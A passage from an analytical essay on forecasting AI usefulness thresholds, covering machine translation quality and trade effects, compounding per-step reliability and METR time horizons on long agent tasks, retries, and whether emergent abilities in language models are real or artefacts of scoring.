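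Guha and Heger (2014), in *Machine Translation for Global E-Commerce on eBay*, give an example from a shopping search. The reference translation is "used musical instruments classical guitar" and the machine produces "musical instruments classical guitar used". All five words match, as do three of the four adjacent pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two four-word sequences. The BLEU score is (1 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^(1/4), or about 71 out of 100, even though both queries return the same items. BLEU scores also can't be compared between languages, so no single score marks the point at which translation becomes useful.

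In 2016 Google announced a translation system that used a neural network to process a whole sentence before translating it. Its older system translated short phrases and joined them together. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, had bilingual people rate translations on a scale from 0 to 6. With the new system, the average rating for English to Spanish rose from 4.89 to 5.43, close to the 5.50 that human translations received. For Chinese to English it rose from 3.69 to 4.26, compared with 4.64 for human translations.

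The new system closed between 58% and 87% of the gap between the old system and human translators across six language directions. Google summarised these results as a 60% reduction in translation errors, though the figure is not based on a count of errors. The test sentences were fairly simple and taken out of context from Wikipedia and news sites.

On a separate English–French test, BLEU rose from 37.0 for an older phrase-based system to 40.35 for the neural one, and the human rating rose from 3.87 to 4.46. Wu and colleagues then tuned the neural system to improve its BLEU score, which reached 41.16, while the human rating fell to 4.44. With 500 sentences, they could have missed a small improvement in quality. Even so, a one-point gain in BLEU does not always correspond to the same gain in quality.

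They also note that neural systems sometimes leave out part of a sentence, a problem they tried to correct. A professional comparing the draft with the original can restore the missing part, but someone who cannot read the original may not realize anything is missing.

### What eBay gained from better titles

The main evidence for a threshold comes from the online marketplace eBay, which translates the titles of foreign listings for buyers. In 2014 it replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator with its own system. According to the MIT News article *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, the share of Spanish titles that expert judges accepted rose from 82% to 90%. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) estimates that the new system raised exports on the platform by 10.9%.

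Their main method relies on the length of titles. A buyer who knows little English can probably work out a two-word title but may be lost in a twelve-word one, so better translation should help sales of long-titled goods most. The researchers compared how sales changed for listings with longer and shorter titles, and found that exports rose by a further 1.06% for each extra word. As a check, they compared countries that got the new system with countries that did not. The study's online appendix (2019) gives the results for three launches:

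| Exports | Translation quality before and after | Change in exports |
|---|---|---|
| US to Spanish-speaking Latin America | 82% to 90% of titles acceptable | +17.5% |
| UK and Ireland to France, Italy and Spain | French 84% to 91%, Italian 89% to 91%, Spanish 82% to 90% | +13.9% |
| English-speaking countries to Russia | rating of 4.00 to 4.64 out of 5 | +17.1% |

The eight-point gain in quality nearly halved the share of unacceptable titles, from 17.6% to 9.8%. If buyers only purchased goods with acceptable titles, sales would grow in proportion to the number of such titles. That would be a 9.5% increase (90.2/82.4 ≈ 1.095), close to the 10.9% that the researchers measured. The assumption is crude, since some buyers read English and others go by the photograph, but it shows that the result does not require anything special to happen between 82% and 90%.

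The appendix contains a similar model. A foreign item is worth w to a buyer and costs p, and s is the buyer's effort or uncertainty in coping with the language. The buyer purchases only if w − p − s is above zero. As with the five typists, each buyer has a threshold, but total purchases can rise smoothly. The model predicts larger effects for cheap goods and for inexperienced buyers, and the researchers found both in Latin America.

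Better quality alone may not have caused the increase. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that the study distinguished "what happened when you had machine translation and when you didn't". That description would fit a new service better than a replacement for Bing.

Some goods did in effect become newly available, because eBay also translated buyers' searches, and a better translation could show them items they would otherwise have missed. Guha and Heger, who worked at eBay, describe a Russian search for leather bags that could correctly become either "bags of genuine leather" or "genuine leather bags". The first found 160 items and the second 47,000. They also report that the in-house system cut unsuccessful searches by 45%, which they link partly to its speed.

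The export figures in the table include this effect, since they cover the translation of searches as well as titles. The comparison by title length is less affected, because better search should help short and long titles alike. The gain therefore probably came from both better search and better titles, with titles responsible for a good part of it.

The three launches do not settle whether a larger improvement in quality brings a larger gain in trade. Russia had by far the biggest rise in BLEU, from 14 to 24, but the effect per word of title was only about 0.5%, half the effect in Latin America. Sanctions after Russia's annexation of Crimea may have distorted the Russian figures. Each launch also had only two levels of quality, before and after, so its results are as consistent with a sudden jump in trade at some threshold as with a gradual rise.

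### Straight lines

In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) built nine English–Spanish systems that differed only in the amount of training text, which they halved each time from 14.7 million sentences to 57,000. BLEU fell from 30.4 for the best system to 24.9 for the worst. Nine professional translators then corrected the machine translations of news articles, each working on output from all nine systems.

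Correcting the best system's output took 4.06 seconds a word and correcting the worst system's took 5.03. The best-fitting line was

seconds per word = 8.88 − 0.16 × BLEU,

so each extra point of BLEU saved about 0.16 seconds a word, or 3–4% of the time. The line accounts for 83% of the variation between systems.

The researchers found no sharp threshold in this range. Going from 25 to 26 reduced correction time about as much as going from 29 to 30, and no single improvement turned a useless system into a useful one. If there were a threshold, correction time would have barely changed over several systems, dropped suddenly, and then leveled off.

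*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found a similar pattern with large language models. In the experiment, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, alone or with one of 13 models. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time per task by 12.3%, raised the translation's grade by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and increased earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, by 16.1%.

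The slope was much steeper for slower translators. Those who had taken longer than the median on a first task without AI saved 21.1% for each tenfold increase in compute. Faster translators saved 4.9%, too little to distinguish from no effect. This fits the ALPAC results, since the people with the worst alternative again gained most.

These results support a serious objection to the argument about usability thresholds. If usefulness rises in a straight line, a system just short of the threshold is almost as helpful as one just past it. Testers who measure how much a system helps people, instead of waiting for people to adopt it, would then see a danger coming several models before it arrived. The objection looks right for work in which a person corrects every sentence.

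Even if the trend is a straight line, there is still a break-even point where machine translation begins to save a translator time, and neither experiment shows anyone crossing it. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn did not time anyone translating from scratch. If their line holds for everyone, a translator who needs 5 seconds a word unaided would break even at a BLEU score of about 24, and one who needs 4 seconds at about 30.5. The first would gain from all nine systems and the second from none, even though the amount of training data differs 250-fold across the systems.

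All of Merali's models were probably past the break-even point for time, which means the experiment probably missed the point at which AI becomes worth using for a translator. Translators took 601 seconds on average without AI and 414 with it. Each tenfold increase in compute saved about 51 seconds, so even the weakest model should have brought the time down to roughly 465 seconds. The experiment also covered only a little over two tenfold increases in compute, and used tasks that took about ten minutes.

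The relationship between translation quality and productivity also may not stay linear as systems improve. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a 2021 study of neural systems, by the software company Memsource and Charles University in Prague, which found "a much more complicated relationship" between the two. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn had used older phrase-based systems, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

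### Who can do without a translator

Differences in what users can do about a bad translation explain much of the conflict between the eBay study and the experiments. A professional who corrects every sentence can fix a poor draft, so each improvement saves a little more work. Shoppers who don't know the language can't correct a listing's title and can only buy or move on, but each improvement lets them understand a few more titles.

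Machine translation became useful early to readers with no other access to a language, because their quality threshold is low. By 2025 large online marketplaces were translating millions of listings a day, each in under a second, which leaves no time for a human check. Between 75% and 82% of online shoppers used automatic translation, though only 49% rated its quality as good. Many people evidently use translations they consider mediocre, which is to be expected when the alternative is a page they cannot read.

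Unchecked translation has also begun to reach whole books. In November 2025 Amazon launched Kindle Translate, a service for authors who publish their own work, initially between English and Spanish and from German into English. Authors can publish the translation without previewing it, after an automatic check by Amazon, and a label tells buyers how the book was translated. Few of these authors could have paid a literary translator, so the usual alternative was no translation. A clumsy sentence may put off a reader, but it is unlikely to injure anyone.

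The threshold for unchecked use is far higher where a mistake could injure someone or cause them to lose a legal right. A US health regulation issued in 2024 required hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. US immigration rules require a translator to certify that the English version of a foreign document is complete and accurate. Such rules are only indirect evidence about accuracy, because they also determine who is responsible for a mistake, and officials may take years to revise them after the technology improves. Meanwhile, a patient without an interpreter may use a phone to translate the same discharge instructions that the hospital is not allowed to machine-translate and hand over without review.

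## How reliability at each step turns into success on long tasks

A translator can repair a poor draft sentence by sentence, but in other tasks one mistake can make the whole job fail. Moving a company's website to a new server, for example, requires copying the files, rebuilding the database, renewing the security certificate and redirecting the traffic, and a single unnoticed mistake can leave the site offline. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents often have the skills for the individual steps of such work but struggle more to string many steps together.

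### Thirty-two steps in a row

Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and a system succeeds at each one with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing the whole task is

P = pⁿ.

A small proportional gain in p produces a proportional gain in P about n times as large. A simulated cyberattack that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test models has 32 steps. On a task of that length, raising p by 1%, from 0.90 to 0.909, raises P by 37%.

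Partial credit rises differently. If the system stops at its first failure, the mean number of steps it finishes is

p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p).

| Success at each step | Whole tasks completed | Mean steps finished, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19.4% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52.4% | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | 27.2 |

When reliability at each step rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the system gets twice as far into the task but still hardly ever finishes. At 0.90, testers who made ten attempts would have about a 70% chance of seeing no completed task. When reliability rises from 0.95 to 0.98, the number of steps completed rises by half and the share of tasks completed nearly triples.

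How sudden the rise looks depends on how much each new model improves. Halving the failure rate per step raises the chance of completing a task to roughly its square root, however many steps there are. On a 32-step task, for example, going from 0.98 to 0.99 reliability per step raises the completion rate from 52.4% to 72.5%, and the square root of 0.524 is 0.724. Starting from a 1% success rate, successive halvings therefore give about 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. A user who needs the system to work one time in four would ignore it at 10% and adopt it at 32%. If a new model removes only a tenth of the failures, 1% becomes 1.6%, and the same user would still ignore it. The claim that a useless system can become useful "within one or two further improvements" therefore holds for this kind of task only if each improvement roughly halves the errors.

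### Uneven steps, shared causes and repairs

The steps in a real task are rarely equally hard. If 31 steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the system completes 7% of tasks. The average step succeeds 96% of the time, and using that average in the formula would give 29%. The hard step is a bottleneck step, meaning that its failure causes most failures of the whole task. Making the other 31 steps perfect would raise the completion rate only to 10%, while raising the bottleneck step's success rate to 90% would raise the completion rate to 66%. The completion rate can therefore jump when a model acquires one particular skill, even if its average accuracy per step has barely changed.

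Failures can also share a cause, which makes the formula's estimate too low. For example, an agent attempting a 32-step task might understand the software in half its runs and succeed at 99% of steps, but misunderstand it in the other half and succeed at 81%. The average is 90%, for which the formula gives a completion rate of 3.4%. The actual rate would be 36%, with nearly all the completions coming from runs in which the agent understood the software.

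Catching and retrying failed steps makes the biggest difference. An agent that notices every failed step and retries it once, with the same 90% chance of success, succeeds at 99% of steps and completes 72.5% of tasks instead of 3.4%. If it notices only half its failures, it completes 16%. Much of an agent's progress on long tasks could therefore come from noticing more of its mistakes, even if it makes them just as often.

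METR has some evidence that this happened. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs by two OpenAI models. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later model. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks. Models also sometimes spoil correct answers when testers prompt them to reconsider, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

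### Adding up numbers

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to calculate how long a task a system can complete. If r is the success rate a user requires, the longest task is about

H = ln(r)/ln(p) steps.

For r = 50%, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time can complete a task of 3 steps, and raising its accuracy to 81% doesn't add another. At 98% it can complete 34 steps, at 99% 69, and at 99.9% 693. The gain from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task the system can complete, though on a test of single steps it would look like the technology was running out of room to improve.

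Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models behave like this. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't have to make a plan or recall any facts, so it could fail only by not carrying out simple instructions correctly.

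Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of the first group, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, kept a correct total for 15 turns in fewer than half its runs. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per step, clearly lower than its accuracy on the first step. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, but accuracy fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption that p is constant.

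The researchers traced part of this decline to the models' own mistakes. They rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models handled a long, correct record almost perfectly but still did worse when the record contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

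In the last experiment, models had to add up a whole list at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that each could handle with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy were constant across steps, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% accurate per step and Gemini about 99.8%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single additions, even though GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long.

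These models all date from 2025, and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed after any mistake, whereas an agent that writes software can run the program, see the error and fix it. A model can also add a long list in any order or in parts, which most long projects do not allow. The experiment shows that errors compound even when each step is trivial, but it is a poor guide to how many steps of real work a model can complete.

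*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives another reason not to measure p on short tasks and extrapolate. In four experiments with two reasoning models, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Most of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. Multiplying success rates from isolated steps would therefore have overestimated success on the longer task.

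### METR's time horizons

Few real tasks come with a step count, so METR measures their length by how long a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took people between a second and 30 hours. They paid professionals to attempt most of them, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted the curve

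P = 1/(1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

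Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, though they grew at the same pace. The size of the gap follows from β, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts at roughly 0.6 on average. At that value, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by about 1.8. Going from 50% success (odds of 1 to 1) to 80% (odds of 4 to 1) therefore requires halving the task's length about 2.3 times, which makes it about five times shorter.

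The curve is this shallow partly because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. To raise its average to 80%, METR would have to choose tasks short enough that GPT-5 always failed at only a few of them.

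### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler description of the same data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate is then

P = 2^(−t/h),

and the 50% horizon h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is the pⁿ formula with human minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

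The model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter. Judged by eye, Ord's curve fit the data roughly as well as METR's and used one adjustable number instead of two, but Ord did not compare them formally. People did not follow the curve. They succeeded at about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes, although a group that mixes strong and weak performers would show the same pattern.

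Ord changed position in February 2026, after seeing a more flexible curve fitted to METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, now thinks that the risk of failure per minute falls as an agent gets further into a task. The new curve can be written

P = 2^(−(t/h)^a),

where a = 1 gives a constant risk and a smaller a gives a falling one. The estimates of a cluster around 0.6 for AI models and are about 0.37 for people.

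The choice of curve matters little near 50% and a great deal at high reliability. With β and a both set to 0.6, the horizons compare with the 50% horizon as follows:

| Required success rate | Constant risk | METR's curve | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/23 |
| 99% | 1/69 | about 1/200 | about 1/1,200 |

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of 10 minutes on the first curve, under 4 minutes on the second and under 40 seconds on the third. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. A business that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 can therefore learn little from a 50% horizon.

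Zhao objects that these curves cannot show whether risk falls during a task. Suppose the risk within every task is constant, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Average success is then 72% on one-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life fitted to the 72% would predict 7% at eight hours. The average declines slowly because nearly all the successes at eight hours come from the easy group. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's, with β at its usual value, is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

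The objection seems right, and it affects how much warning a tester gets. On METR's average curve, doubling the horizon raises a 1% success rate only to 1.8%. On a single task with a constant risk, the same doubling raises it from 1% to 10%. Success across a broad mixture of tasks can therefore rise gradually while individual tasks go fairly abruptly from hopeless to feasible. Total use of a speech recogniser rose gradually in the same way, although each typist switched at once. Success on one particular harmful task will probably improve less gradually than the average.

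### Horizons in November 2026

By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures to use in setting an upper limit. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

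On 20 November, METR published an updated assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). On the new tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

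The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in those estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

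The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability, depending on where it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for a model. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon may grow quickly partly because longer tasks in that range are not much harder.

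Horizons also do not transfer well to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This suggests that a model with a week-long horizon on tasks with a clear right answer could have a horizon of an hour or two on ordinary research. Because the comparison is between different kinds of task, it does not show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

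### Trying again

All the success rates so far are for a single attempt. If a system completes a task with probability q, and a user makes k independent attempts and can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 299. To have an even chance of finishing the 32-step task, someone with one attempt needs about 98% reliability per step, while someone with 100 attempts needs only about 86%. At 86% reliability per step, a tester who ran the task ten times would probably record ten failures.

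Retries help much less when nobody can tell which attempt worked. Suppose q is 1% and an automatic check passes every success but also passes 5% of failures. Only about one in six of the attempts that pass will be real successes. Taking the most common answer can't replace the check, because the right answer will seldom be the most common if only 1% of attempts produce it. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting in their addition task, where models were right far more than 1% of the time, and it only slightly lengthened the lists the models could handle.

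Attempts also have to be cheap. At a 1% success rate a user needs 100 attempts on average, so if each costs $50, a success costs $5,000. The main expense may be the time a person spends reviewing each attempt, as in the GDPval calculation. Some attempts cannot be repeated because the first failure uses up the materials or alerts the target.

Finally, a system may make the same mistake every time it attempts a task. GPT-5's average success rate on tasks near its horizon was about 50%, so ten independent attempts at each task should have solved 99.9% of them. But if GPT-5 can never solve a third of the tasks, it will never solve more than about 67%, however many attempts it gets. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found this tendency across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. Independent runs would have done so in about 60% of cases.

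However, "never" overstates what METR observed. METR now makes six runs per task, and a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all six 94% of the time. Testers would then record the task as impossible for the model, just like tasks it really cannot do. But a user with 100 independent attempts and a reliable way to check the results would probably complete it.

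## Whether sudden abilities come from the model or from the score

Step 2 of the argument assumes that AI systems improve steadily. Many researchers began to doubt this in the early 2020s, because language models seemed unable to do certain tasks until they reached a particular size, and then did them fairly well. If abilities appear this suddenly, a tester who finds nothing today has no trend to extrapolate. Other researchers replied that the jumps came from how the tests were scored.

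### Arithmetic that appeared at 13 billion parameters

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By their definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, even though the compute used to train them varied by several orders of magnitude. The score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Scores on sums with four or five digits did not rise until the version with 175 billion parameters, which took about 13 times as much compute to train.

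Experts could misread a flat score too. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on the Word in Context test, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same kind of design but was trained with about eight times as much compute, later did better than guessing.

### The same answers scored two ways

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come mostly from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, independently of the others. Its expected share of correct digits is p. But if the answer has L digits and only a perfect answer counts, its expected score is p^L, the same formula as for a task with many steps.

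Six hypothetical models, A to F, illustrate the effect. Training reduces a model's loss, which for a single digit is −ln p, and each model has half the loss of the one before.

| Model | Share of digits correct | Five-digit answers fully correct | Ten-digit answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| B | 45% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| C | 67% | 14% | 1.8% |
| D | 82% | 37% | 14% |
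| E | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| F | 95% | 78% | 61% |

On a test of 100 ten-digit sums, the six models would typically get about 0, 0, 2, 14, 37 and 61 right. The share of correct digits had already more than tripled by model C, though arithmetic would seem to appear at model D. Doubling the answer's length delays success by exactly one model, which fits GPT-3's later success on longer sums.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. They kept the models' answers and changed only the score, counting the symbols they would have to change to correct each answer, and the jump disappeared. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got a sum exactly right. The earlier zeros came partly from tests too small to detect rare successes.

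They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified there appeared under just two scores, one requiring an exact match and the other the right choice from a list. This count is weaker evidence than the rescored sums, since it may partly reflect how often testers use those two scores. But the researchers also produced a jump on purpose, by counting only image reconstructions whose error was below a chosen limit. Under that score, networks that had improved smoothly seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

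### Why an artefact can still be dangerous

A summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI discusses these results under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The heading goes well beyond the paper, which explicitly leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), that for many tasks the all-or-nothing score measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add. Snell, Wallace and colleagues make the same point about policy decisions in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024).

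Both sides can be right, because whether a jump is an artefact of the metric depends on how the model changed, while whether it is harmless depends on what people can do with the model. For example, a phone number with one wrong digit reaches a stranger, so a model that recalls phone numbers could improve smoothly from 45% to 90% of digits correct and still be useless for most calls.

A near miss is still useful to someone who can correct it, as with the draft transcripts. A user who knows that exactly one of the ten digits is wrong has only 90 numbers to try (nine other digits in each of ten positions), which is tedious but possible if a wrong call has no consequences.

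The mirage argument supports the case for usability thresholds, though it is often taken as reassurance. In that argument, an ability improves steadily while complete successes stay rare at first and then become common within a few models. It is reassuring in that a tester with a finer score could have seen the improvement.

### Jumps that survive a finer score

Some jumps remain even when researchers change the score. In the 2023 post, Wei pointed to a task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Even the loss on the correct answers had a sharp bend, and several partial-credit scores from BIG-Bench rose at the same model size as the strict one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a similar pattern on two broad knowledge tests, one in English and one in Chinese. The probability that models gave to the correct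 option stayed flat until their overall training loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise.

These curves bend more than they jump, since improvement after the bend can be gradual. But a forecaster who has data only from the flat part would still fail to predict that improvement.

The most direct evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026). The study used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers had saved copies throughout training. It covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting point. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a sequence from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, or working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

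The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the correct next word or symbol, so a near miss would have shown up. That probability stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied widely between runs of models of the same size. Larger models learned earlier on average, and some runs of the smallest models never learned to repeat the sequence.

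They then looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on when it predicts the next one. The relevant heads typically spread their attention over many words before the jump and concentrated it on the few that mattered afterwards, which is what "sparse" means in the title. The researchers took the attention patterns from the copy saved just after the jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it, without changing that copy's parameters. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier copy could therefore already do much of the rest of the task, but it was drawing on the wrong words.

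A sceptic could still object that a jump in probability may reflect steady progress, because probability rises exponentially as loss falls. If the loss on the right word falls steadily from 10 to 5, its probability rises only from 0.005% to 0.7%, but a further fall from 5 to 0 raises it to 100%.

The second half of the study partly answers this. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial puzzles. In one puzzle, each of 16 output digits depended on 3 of 16 input digits, and the model had to discover which 3. The loss itself stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, one output digit at a time. When the researchers nudged the model's attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once. The delay came from the search for the right inputs, which produced almost no visible progress until it succeeded.

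So some jumps are real, at least for elementary abilities in models with under a billion parameters. It is an open question whether sophisticated abilities in much larger models arrive the same way. These jumps also happened during training, whereas testers usually see finished models. A tester would notice a jump only if one model's training ended before the ability appeared and the next model's training continued past that point.

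There is also a theoretical reason to expect some real jumps between models of different sizes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, a 2024 paper, describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A model with too few layers would not solve the task at that difficulty, however finely its performance was scored.

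### Smooth averages made of sudden gains

Individual skills can appear suddenly even though overall loss falls smoothly as models grow, just as total use of the speech recogniser rose gradually although each typist switched abruptly. If a test has 1,000 questions that each require a different skill, and every new model suddenly gains 50 of those skills, the score rises by five percentage points each time.

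Baherwani and colleagues think something like this happens in language models, as an earlier theory proposed. In their artificial puzzle, the overall loss was averaged over only 16 output digits, so individual drops were still visible. Ordinary text draws on far more skills, so the individual drops are hard to distinguish in the average. Even within the sequence-copying task, models learned to handle different examples at different points in training.

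A steady average is therefore a poor guide to which skill a model will gain next, and a dangerous use may depend on one or two skills that barely affect the average. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a related mismatch. During training, models swung abruptly between patterns of behaviour on the paper's own tests, while their performance on ten common datasets stayed stable. The swings appeared even when the researchers measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.

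### Predicting an ability before it arrives

Finding a smooth curve after an ability has appeared is much easier than using one to predict when it will appear. In 2023, Wei noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but that other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half its compute. A smooth substitute score would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the strict score, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

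Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the strict score and measured it more finely. They let a model attempt each problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 times, and divided the successes by the attempts. This reveals success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They expected the success rate P to follow

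P = e^(−c·N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α come from fitting the curve to small models.

They trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict how a model with 2.4 billion would score before training it. They predicted 5.987% on a set of programming problems, and the model scored 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four predictions. The least accurate was for a game of guessing films from emoji, where they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%. The extrapolation was short, since the largest model needed only about two and a half times the compute of the next largest.

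On five of eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, performance improved faster than the formula allows, and the improvement accelerated as models grew. Hu and colleagues could fit a curve to these results afterwards but did not predict them. They suggest that a model may contain two internal methods for the same task, and that the weaker one improves faster and eventually overtakes the other. If so, early data would reflect the method that is later overtaken. They also prove that the acceleration cannot be explained by a task needing several steps, because if each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly holds back the whole task.

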